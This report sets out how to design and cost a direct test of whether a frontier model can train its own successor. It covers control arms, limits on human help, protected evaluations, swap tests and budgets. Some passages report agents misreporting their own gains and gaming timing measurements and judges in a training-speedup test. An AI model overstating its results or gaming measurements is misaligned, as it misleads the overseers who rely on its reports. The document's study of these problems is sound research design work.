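# Testing directly whether a frontier AI model can train its own successor

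## What the direct test is and why researchers want it

In a direct test of AI self-improvement, an AI model (the developer model) does the research and engineering needed to build the next model (the successor), with the computing power and data that a company would normally devote to the job. The experimenters then evaluate the successor. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design machines better than itself. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes the modern version of this idea, recursive self-improvement, as an AI system creating a better AI system, which in turn creates one better still. Nobody appears to have published a direct test with frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

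Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has a model called Claude Opus 4.8 and a more capable one called Claude Mythos. Suppose many copies of Opus 4.8 replaced all of Anthropic's researchers, with full control of the company's computers and data, and were told to train a model as good as Mythos. If they succeeded, an observer could compare the months and computing power they used with what the human staff would have needed. If they failed, the interesting question would be how long it will take before a model can succeed.

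The obstacle to the direct test is the amount of computing it needs. A serious attempt would tie up a leading company's computers for months, and the company would lose the products and research that those computers would otherwise have yielded. Outside researchers therefore cannot run the test and rely on proxies, smaller measurements that stand in for it, such as asking an AI agent to speed up the training of a small image classifier.

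Informed people disagree about what the full experiment would show. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, considered a similar scenario in April 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She guessed that if teams of agents took over all AI research and engineering, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She held this view loosely. She thought tens of thousands of agents writing poor code might still push the frontier forward a little over some years, and she would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI could already do this. She also pointed out that someone would have to look deliberately for the point at which AI can barely manage the research, because no company would bother to hand over its research that early.

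### How companies build a frontier model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. To build one, engineers gather data such as text and code, remove duplicates and junk, and decide the proportions of the mixture. Meanwhile, researchers test changes to the network's design, the training method or the data on models small enough to train quickly. They extrapolate from results at several sizes to judge whether a benefit will persist at full scale, which it sometimes doesn't.

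Pretraining comes next. The network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, and each error leads to a small adjustment of the numbers inside it. At the frontier, this takes a great many chips running together for a long time. Hardware fails, or the error rate jumps and the team has to decide whether to restart from an earlier point in the run. Post-training turns this text predictor into a model that follows instructions and completes tasks. It uses worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The team then evaluates the model's ability, reliability and danger, and uses the results to revise its work in the earlier stages.

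Real work does not divide neatly into that sequence. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI tried to list everything that AI research and development consists of. It considered sorting the work by training stage but decided against it, because too many tasks, such as writing code for experiments, recur at every stage, and others fit none. The list instead groups more than sixty tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle. One category covers running things, which includes monitoring training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips working and quick to recover from failures.

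A coarser division matters more for the direct test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, separates engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Cleaning the data and keeping the final training run going count as engineering, while deciding that a gain seen on a small model justifies risking the final run on it counts as research. According to Anthropic, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

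How much that gap would matter depends on how often progress needs a new idea. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* that it seldom does. He describes a field that mostly takes a working system, enlarges some part of it, fixes what breaks, and enlarges it again. Inventions on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) instead predicts that major improvements requiring new ideas or fundamental design changes will remain human work for the foreseeable future. Both could be right. If the next model requires only enlargement and repair, a developer model with no originality could build it but stall a few generations later. A direct test over a single generation would provide little evidence about whether that would happen.

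### What the full experiment would capture

The first argument for the direct test is that it leaves out no part of the work. Benchmark designers usually choose the task and define the score, but those decisions are large parts of a researcher's job. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small, old model with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success. Problems that occur at large scale are also hard to reproduce in a small test. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging setting. A test on one chip would never contain that fault. In the direct test, such faults would arise without being planted, and the developer model would first have to notice them.

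Success in small experiments does not always carry over to larger models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude agents had worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

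The second argument is that results from indirect tests are hard to convert into claims about frontier models. Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speedup, since the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left. Using it to predict anything about the next frontier model requires a chain of assumptions, each open to dispute. A direct test avoids these assumptions because it produces a frontier model, which evaluators can score on the same scales as any other.

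The direct test would measure something close to what economists of the subject want to know. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a "core feedback loop" in terms of how much a one-unit increase in a model's capabilities raises the capabilities of the next generation. Many things could weaken that loop, including shortages of human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training or running the AI researchers. An analyst using a proxy has to guess how much each shortage would matter, whereas the direct test's result would reflect their effects. For instance, if good ideas and trial runs are strong complements, a more capable developer model with the same chips gains little, because it spends its time waiting for results, and the direct test would include that delay.

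Even so, one handover would not measure the loop, because the loop is a rate of change and measuring it requires at least two developer models of different ability. Some of the successor's gain might also have come from the extra computing power alone, so the design needs a control arm, a parallel run with the same budget and no new research.

### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

People who say a test would show whether AI can improve itself may have quite different outcomes in mind. A note by two of the economics paper's authors, published by METR, sorts the current uses of "recursive self-improvement" into three groups. In all three, a model's capabilities feed back into making better models, but the amount of feedback differs.

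Under the loosest definition, any feedback counts. METR's note lists the researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use the term this way. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun observes in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that the process began years ago by this standard, since people already use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Establishing this doesn't require an expensive experiment.

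A stricter use reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term in their technical work and define "self-sustaining acceleration" instead: progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their basic model, *A* stands for algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability), *Ȧ* for the rate at which *A* improves, and *C* for AI capabilities. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself when

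ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1.

The first term describes how past discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. In ordinary industries it is well below 1, so progress needs more and more researchers. The product describes the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make more capable models, which then find better algorithms. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a 15% rise in research productivity for each extra point. From thin data, they roughly estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, with signs that it is increasing.

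The third use requires full autonomy. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human involvement. Clark has used the term for both ends of the range. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey by Cunningham (2026), quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity gains compound.

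A direct test with no humans in it checks almost exactly what the third definition describes. It is weaker evidence about the second than it seems. I. J. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it need not, if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short. A developer model could pass the test by producing a slightly better successor even if each generation improved by less than the one before.

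### Acceleration with people still in the loop

A model could also fail a test of full autonomy even though AI progress has sped up enormously, because people still do some indispensable part of the work. This is the more serious problem for anyone who wants the test to warn them of that acceleration.

AI could greatly speed up the building of a model without being able to build one alone. Suppose that choosing research directions takes 5% of the effort, that only people can do it, and that AI makes the other 95% go ten times as fast. The whole job then takes 14.5% of its former time, a speedup of nearly seven. Without the people, it might produce nothing. These figures are invented, and they ignore experiments that can't be sped up. Anthropic reasons similarly when it says that compounding acceleration would follow even if Claude never acquired good research taste. METR's *Updated Review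 of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objects that the report's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Cotra's farming comparison makes the same point. Tractors contribute hugely to a harvest, but without people there would be no harvest. A test of full autonomy measures only the loss from removing the humans, which is separate from the loss from removing the machines. Growth figures alone cannot replace this test. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models development as a series of cycles and finds that improvements can begin to amplify one another before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can also be fast without amplification.

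The best reply is to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement). At 3 the AI does large chunks under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and corrects. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied this scale to the company's own research in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of the work in August and level 5 for none of it. A test with no human help would therefore require level 5 on every task at once, when Anthropic had not yet recorded it in any area it measured. However, a company may keep a supervisor on work that would have gone well without one.

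A direct test could use the same grades. In the strictest version, people write the opening instructions and then leave. In a milder one, they answer questions at fixed intervals, and in the mildest, they choose the research direction and the developer model does everything else. The test then measures how good the successor is at each level of help, so the experiment still gives useful results if the model fails the strictest version. Hours alone are a poor measure of help, because a technician who spends ten hours replacing dead chips contributes less to the research than a scientist who spends ten minutes vetoing a bad plan for the final training run. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls for any claim of autonomous self-improvement to specify how much humans were involved and where.

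The outcomes can also be graded. Cotra calls it "adequacy" when AI alone can make any progress, "parity" when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. The Opus 4.8 experiment tests for adequacy. Testing for parity would also require measuring how the human staff would fare without AI. Parity is probably the more important milestone for the pace of progress. Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, expected adequacy within the next couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later.

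Clark's forecast, from May 2026, is bolder. He put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He did not expect this in 2026, but thought that a model might train its successor from end to end within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept below the frontier. He wrote that frontier models would be harder because they cost far more and depend on many people working extremely hard. His evidence is a collection of benchmark trends, which he concedes are individually flawed. Because he forecasts only that a system could "plausibly" build its successor, he could be right without anyone running the experiment. The order he predicts seems right, since a failed attempt to train a small model would waste less money. But he also describes the field as advancing by enlarging systems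 and fixing what breaks, and a small proof of concept would avoid most of those failures.

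## Designing the comparison

Suppose a developer model trains a successor that scores higher than the model it started from. The improvement could come from good research by the developer model, extra computing power, a recipe the developer model had memorised, or an engineer who rescued a failing run. The designer has to plan the experiment so that these explanations predict different results.

### Choosing the claim

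Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems, one about the finished system and four about the process that built it. They use "improver" to mean whatever proposes the changes. In a direct test, the improver is the developer model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. They use "audit" to mean an evaluation that played no part in choosing which changes to keep.

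| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The successor outperforms the starting model | Scores for both on tasks that nobody used for selection, from an independent grader, with equal computing power at test time | A rise in the score that guided development |
| Accumulation | Gains build up over successive rounds | An audit of the retained version at each round, on a fixed set of tasks | One audit at the end |
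| Repeatability | The process would produce gains again | At least two complete reruns from the same start, each with an audit, and the spread between them | Repeated tests of one finished model |
| Better improver | A later improver builds better successors than an earlier one | A swap test: both improvers work from the same start with the same budget | A better final product |
| Compounding | The improver's advantage itself grows | A series of swap tests, with the total cost | A few successful rounds |

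None of these claims implies all the others. A process might reliably end in a gain even if performance drops in some rounds. Chen and colleagues describe a system, DataFoundry, that performed best after two rounds. In the third, its score on finance questions fell from 66.1 to 58.3, so a single audit after that round would have missed the peak.

A single handover at the frontier can support the claim that the successor is a better product. With a suitable control arm, it can also show how much of the gain the developer model caused. Showing that the result is repeatable would require doing the whole run at least twice, and Chen and colleagues advise researchers who cannot repeat the run to limit their claim to the one they observed. A team that waits for the scores before choosing its claim will be tempted to pick the most exciting one that seems to fit. One sign of this is an announcement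 of recursive self-improvement supported only by the final model's scores.

### Fixing the starting state

Every arm of the experiment needs an identical copy of the starting materials: model weights, training code, data, and the notes and logs from earlier experiments. The developer model has to produce everything else.

In the Opus 4.8 thought experiment, Anthropic's files might already contain the plans for Mythos. Opus 4.8 could then follow those plans, and the experimenters would credit it with research that people had done. To prevent this, the experimenters can restore the files to a date before people made the relevant discoveries.

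The developer model's own memory is harder to wind back. Fulcrum, a research group, ran into this problem in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, where agents tried to shorten the training of a small image classifier. Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 had memorised the whole of an earlier record-holding program, and Claude Fable 5 had memorised the faster one that replaced it. If Fulcrum had started every agent from a slow, ordinary program and measured the improvement, each could have reproduced a known program without doing any research. Fulcrum therefore gave the agents the best known program at the start. This made recall useless but left less room for improvement, and Fulcrum had to move Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 back to the older program because they could not beat the record.

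Even with that precaution, one Fable run ended with a report of an improvement from about 12 seconds to 1.88. The run had actually started at about 2.17 seconds, and several of the techniques listed in the report were already in the program Fulcrum had provided. Experimenters should work out the developer model's contribution by comparing the final code with the frozen starting copy rather than relying on the model's own account.

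Memorisation does not always distort results this much. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system that proposes research ideas, could retrieve only papers published before January 2026. Its developers asked five models about ten later papers each and found no reliable recall. They acknowledge, however, that a retrieval cutoff cannot control what a model already knows. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, found that agents did not consistently do better on findings published before a model's training cutoff, but its samples were small and the cutoff dates were approximate.

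A direct test is probably more exposed than either, because the valuable knowledge could fit into a short recipe. *Athanor* (2026), a system for automated post-training research, notes that published reports usually give the final recipe and omit the search that led to it. A developer model that had memorized such a recipe could skip that search, which is the expensive part of the job. Its logs would show unusually few failed experiments and an early proposal that closely matched the real successor's design. The danger would be greatest if the company had trained the developer model on internal documents.

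The model can legitimately inherit research notes, but the designer should know how much they help. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared attempts at the same tasks with and without a file of lessons that the model had written after a related task. The workspaces were separate, and only that file passed between them. A direct test could include a small version of this comparison. Sunehag (2026) notes in *From Grind to Grasp* that removing all the inherited materials measures their combined value, while removing one measures its value given the rest, and the separate values need not add up to the total.

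The starting weights can also contain answers to the final exam. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that some public base models (pretrained only) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. Starting every arm from the same weights does not entirely solve this, because one developer's post-training may be better than another's at getting the model to recall memorised answers.

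### Control arms and the AI-attributable gain

Let *s* be the frozen starting state and *B* the budget of computing power, data and time. Write *Y*(*d*) for the audited score of the successor that developer *d* builds from *s* with budget *B*, and *Y*₀ for the starting model's score. *M* is the developer model under test, and *R* is a rerun of the old recipe with no new research. Then

performance delta = *Y*(*M*) − *Y*₀

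AI-attributable gain = E[*Y*(*M*)] − E[*Y*(*R*)]

where E means the average over repeated runs. If the starting model scored 100, the rerun 106 and the developer model's successor 109 (invented figures), the delta would be 9 and the AI-attributable gain 3. With only one run in each arm, some unknown part of those 3 points would be luck.

Rerunning the old recipe with the larger computing budget shows how much of the improvement comes from the added computing power alone. Without this rerun, the developer model would get credit for the whole improvement, and the mistake would be hard to spot from the final score alone. One clue would be that the old recipe's past results, extrapolated to the larger budget, already predicted most of the improvement.

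Designers can match the computing power of the two arms in two ways, and the choice changes what the gain means. If both arms use the same amount for the final training run, the difference measures how much better the new recipe is. If both use the same total, the rerun's final run also gets the computing power that the developer model used on experiments, and the difference shows whether the research improved the result more than a larger run would have. Chen and colleagues ask researchers to state which quantity they match, because an equal number of proposals can still involve very different amounts of computing or time. Designers should also decide in advance how to adapt the old recipe to a larger run, because badly chosen settings would weaken the rerun and make the developer model look better than it is.

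A human team, *H*, provides the comparison most people have in mind when they ask whether AI can replace researchers: *Y*(*M*) − *Y*(*H*). Without it, evaluators could not tell whether a positive AI-attributable gain was only a tenth of what the staff would have achieved. The team must work without AI to serve as a clean control, but researchers who now use AI every day may do worse under that rule than people who never depended on it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes comparisons between human, AI and mixed teams, warns that recruiting people with the right expertise is expensive, but adds that comparing an AI-only result with an existing human baseline costs little.

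A mixed arm, *HM*, in which people work with the model, needs two comparisons. *Y*(*HM*) − *Y*(*H*) measures what the model adds to the people. Researchers often call this "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. *Y*(*HM*) − *Y*(*M*) measures what the people add to the model, which can be negative. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) analyses clinical data in which clinicians with AI assistance did better than clinicians alone but not better than the model alone. With results like these, a company that made only the first comparison would see that the model helped its staff but miss that the staff didn't improve on the model's score.

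The last arm puts the previous model, *P*, in charge. The difference *Y*(*M*) − *Y*(*P*) shows whether a more capable model does better research, which a feedback loop depends on. Both models need the same tools and human help, or the difference will partly reflect those instead.

If the designer can include only one control, it should be the rerun, which is needed to calculate the AI-attributable gain and requires no second research staff. All arms need separate workspaces, because human researchers who saw the developer model's findings halfway through would adopt the good ones, and the gap between the arms would shrink for reasons unrelated to ability.

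### Rules on human help

People will intervene in any run this expensive, if only because a company is unlikely to let a model commit months of computing power without approval. The rules should specify in advance who picks the research directions, who approves large runs and who repairs failures.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open language model, grades automation much as Epoch AI does, but its levels are easier to convert into such rules. At the third level, for example, AI designs and monitors routine experiments but refers major failures, budget changes and consequential interpretations to people. Another option is to choose from fixed modes, such as the seven in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), an automated research system. These range from no human input to approval at every stage, and one pauses only for literature screening, experiment design and a final quality review. Picking a mode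 before the run prevents the staff from supervising more closely when the results disappoint.

A person who vetoes an experiment can be supplying research judgement. If a company needs a veto for safety or cost, the approver should apply written criteria and not judge whether the experiment is likely to work.

A count of interventions measures help no better than hours do. *Pando* (2026), a study of methods for explaining what neural networks do, lists 22 human inputs during 25.5 hours of an agent's work. The most consequential was a suggestion, less than four hours in, to "try radical approaches". It ended a string of small tweaks, although the agent came up with the approach that followed. The researchers also rewrote the evaluation code, which made it run five times as fast. In a direct test, a speedup like that would amount to a larger budget, so every arm would need it.

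*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) publishes a complete record of human interventions across a research programme. People wrote the brief, gave the agent access to the literature, told it to favour structural innovation once progress stalled, and required it to read its full research log at the start of each session. The study classes all of these interventions as strategic and says that the agent made every tactical decision. That division of labour is reasonable for some purposes, but it would be a poor basis for claiming full autonomy, because Anthropic sees large gaps in Claude's ability to choose when to abandon a line of work.

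*MatHarness* (2026), a system for research on materials, sorts interventions by their role:

- setting the initial question and resources
- supplying missing scientific information
- correcting a local error
- changing the goal
- requiring or forbidding a method
- settling a conflict that the system cannot resolve
- stopping or redirecting the work

A direct test could use the same categories and also record what the person had seen and whether the developer model had asked for help. The team should also save the project's state just before each important intervention. It could then resume a small experiment from that point without the help to see how much the help mattered.

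The log should break the results down by type of work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that a company-wide average can hide lines of research in which AI already leads every task. In a direct test, a high average can instead hide one indispensable human decision. Sunehag recommends counting human hours and machine operations separately, since one can fall while the other rises.

If experimenters neglect these rules, progress will tend to jump soon after people step in, and a second team that gives less help may fail to reproduce the result. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics project whose author reported about two human repairs to the software for every change the system accepted. A graph of accepted changes alone would not have shown how much people helped.

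### Fixing the evaluation in advance

A developer model will try many changes and keep those that score well, which looks like progress even when there is none. Suppose it tests 99 changes, all as good as the starting recipe, and accepts each one whose noisy score beats the best so far. Counting the starting recipe's score as the first, the *k*th score is the highest yet with probability 1/*k*. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with normally distributed errors, the reported gain would average about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. On fresh tasks the expected gain would be zero. Their calculation assumes independent errors, which real projects often don't have, so it illustrates the effect without predicting its size.

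The final tasks must not be used to select anything, including which saved version of the successor to report. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, recommend three separate sources of evidence: one for the developer to learn from, one for deciding whether to accept a change, and one for the final report. They would set the acceptance thresholds in advance, run the final tests on disposable copies of the successor, and withhold the results until the whole run is over.

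*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve language models, follows a similar plan. After each round, the agent sees results on substitute tests, but the final benchmarks are never in its environment. The agent can change the training data and a limited set of training options, and the rest of the process stays fixed.

A frontier developer model is harder to isolate, because it may need the web to gather data and read research. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's search can return pages that name the benchmark, documents with a question's exact wording or specific context, or the answer itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of automated research systems, argues that lasting protection requires tests written after the model's training cutoff. In a direct test of successor training, the benchmark questions should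 also be newer than any data the developer model could collect for its successor. If this protection fails, the successor will show large gains on public benchmarks and much smaller gains on private tests of the same skills.

The grader needs as much care as the tasks. Imagine that the grader used during development favours long, confident answers, and call the size of that bias *b*. If the final grader shares a fraction λ of the bias, Chen and colleagues show that the audit will misstate the gain by

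λ × E[*b*(successor) − *b*(starting model)].

At λ = 0 the two graders' errors are unrelated, and at λ = 1 the final grader has all of the bias. Switching to another company's model does not guarantee a low λ. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained against its own judge, and the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy on hidden answers stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors. Better references include code that checks the answer by running it, and experts whose agreement with one another has been measured. The designer should test the grader against such a reference on the successor's outputs, since training may have taught the successor to exploit weaknesses in the grader that did not show up with the starting model.

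The developer model must not be able to alter the measurement. In Fulcrum's test, Fable's measured improvement in training time was 22.0%, but only 7.6% remained in its best run after people removed the changes that gamed the timing.

### The swap test

A better successor does not show that the improver has become better. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two starting systems, A and B, both score zero, but any improver, old or new, gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new one would appear 0.7 better, although the two are equally good. An improver that has become better can also appear worse, because its gains may shrink as the system it works on approaches the limit of what the tests can measure.

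In an ordinary sequence of generations, the improver and the system change together. More data from the same sequence cannot separate them if each system appears with only one improver. A swap test breaks the link by giving both improvers the same job:

1. Freeze the earlier and later improvers, including their tools and notes, so that neither changes during the test.
2. Give each an identical copy of one starting system. Two different systems with the same score will not do, as A and B show.
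3. Match the budgets, permissions and human help.
4. Have each improver build a successor, more than once if possible.
5. Audit all the successors on the same protected tasks and compare the average gains.

The comparison should estimate *g*(*s*, *I*₂) − *g*(*s*, *I*₁), where *g*(*s*, *I*) is the expected audited gain when improver *I* works from start *s*, *I*₁ is the earlier improver and *I*₂ is the later one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a test of a system called MetaRSI, in which the original improver added 4.9 points and its updated version added 7.2 from the same start. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which sets out a similar design for robotics, adds that the later improver's own gain must be positive, because otherwise it could win by doing less damage than the earlier one.

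Researchers seldom run this comparison. Chen and colleagues found that only 4 of 26 studies claiming a better improver ran it with matched budgets. The result can also be inconclusive, as it was for the "ignition test" in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026).

With frontier models, even step 2 takes some planning. If Opus 4.8 builds its successor by further training its own weights, and the successor later does the same, the two start from different weights. Both must instead improve a third system, or the same saved copy of Opus 4.8. The successor may also have learned from the records of its own construction. If it is given the task its parent had, it could repeat the method that worked and seem to be a better researcher than it is. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a control for this kind of problem that keeps the improver but withholds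 the knowledge it acquired in earlier rounds. That works when the knowledge is stored as notes in a file, but knowledge in the weights is harder to remove, so the designer would need a starting system whose best improvements neither model has seen.

Using only one starting point may also make the results look too favorable. Sunehag observes that a fixed level of performance can become easier to reach even if the next comparable improvement is no easier to make. A later model might repeat last year's progress in half the time and still struggle with this year's problems. Testing each improver from both an old starting point and a recent one would reveal this, but it would require four sets of runs instead of two.

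## What a frontier test would cost and how long it would take

No company has published a budget for a direct test, so a designer has to assemble one from figures that analysts worked out for other purposes. Let *F* be the cost of the final training run, *X* the cost of the computing power for experiments, and *I* the cost of inference, which here means running the agents that do the research. One arm costs *F* + *X* + *I*, and the whole experiment costs roughly

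arms × repeats × (*F* + *X* + *I*).

Most public discussion is about *F*, although *X* is probably the largest of the three. Cunningham and colleagues say that one of the biggest unknowns in the economics of self-improvement is how laboratories divide research spending between people, data, experiments and inference. The totals below therefore indicate only the scale of the expense.

### The final training run

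The most detailed public estimate for a single run is for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images of a data centre and other evidence that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days in 2024, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric mean of each range gives a cost of about $390 million. The low values together give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, but the true values are unlikely to be all low or all high.

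Later runs were larger. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert such counts into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second, utilisation is the share of that speed the run reaches, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. With their values for pretraining (9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 15% to 35% utilisation and $1.50 to $3 an hour), a run the size of Grok 4's would cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. They chose low utilisation because the Chinese companies they studied use H800 chips, which have slower memory and connections than H100s. A run on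 H100s would probably cost close to the bottom of the range, although reinforcement learning would raise the cost because it uses chips less efficiently.

There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed models of 2026, such as Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI labels even its figure for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, speculative, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a test designer might estimate the compute for a mid-2026 model by multiplying Grok 4's figure by five. But individual models depart from the trend. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5 but probably used more compute in total, including experiments.

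The calculations below assume a final run costing $1 billion.

### The experiments

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of it went on the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese developers, they found that the share was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. Those figures come from the companies' stock-market listing documents and cover spending from mid-2024 to autumn 2025. The rest of the spending at all three companies went on trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

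OpenAI's share is less certain than its decimal place suggests. Journalists saw documents that the company had shown investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, which the accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion for research. If it had counted only the $1 billion, the share for final runs would be 12%.

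MiniMax therefore spent about $3.40 on other research computing for every dollar it spent on final runs, and OpenAI spent about $9.40. With a $1 billion final run, *X* would be $3.4 billion to $9.4 billion. This range may be too high for a single successor, since the companies' experiments also served other products and later generations. But a developer model with poor judgement would waste more trial runs than a good research team.

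The assumed $1 billion is plausible for a flagship model but could easily be off by a factor of two. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use of Claude in the first half of 2026. If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of that, they cost $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion for all models together over those six months.

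The choice of target also affects the cost. Denain and Wu argue that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip much of the exploration. MiniMax's high share for final runs fits that argument, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. If the argument is right, asking Opus 4.8 to reach the level of Mythos would be cheaper than asking the best available model to surpass itself, partly because a developer can imitate an existing model's behaviour or train on its output. But the cheaper test would show less about whether a model can discover anything new.

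### Running the agents

OpenAI's researchers already use agents heavily, which gives a starting point for estimating the cost of a test. According to the November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at the list prices outside customers pay. At the 90th percentile, it was $23,000. If a test needed as much agent time as 500 researchers use in 90 days (both numbers are assumptions), it would cost 500 × 90 × $2,400 = $108 million at the median rate, or about $1.04 billion at the 90th-percentile rate.

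Multiplying the median by the headcount understates even OpenAI's present bill, because the heaviest users raise the average above the median. A tenth of the researchers use at least $23,000 a day and another 40% at least $2,400, so the average is at least $3,260 and the total cost at least $147 million. In a direct test, the agents would also have to do the work that the 500 researchers now do themselves. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts current use at 5.7 eight-hour agent-workdays per researcher per day, which for 500 researchers is equivalent to 950 agents working around the clock.

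These numbers go out of date quickly. The August row below comes from the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and the September row from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Month in 2026 | Median use per researcher per day | 90th percentile | 500 researchers, 90 days, median | 500 researchers, 90 days, 90th percentile |
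|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 | $27 million | $315 million |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | $68 million | $495 million |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | $108 million | $1.04 billion |

The median was only about $50 a day in April, judging from an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. A planner using that figure would have budgeted about $2 million.

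The agents cost the laboratory less than list price. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If OpenAI's margin is similar, which outsiders can't check, agent time with a list price of $108 million costs it about $16 million to supply. List price is still a useful measure of lost sales, because a company with more demand than its chips can serve gives up revenue whenever its own agents use them.

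The agents also need monitoring. The Rundown AI reports OpenAI's estimate that this takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. At 20%, monitoring adds about $22 million at the median rate and $207 million at the higher one.

### From one arm to a whole experiment

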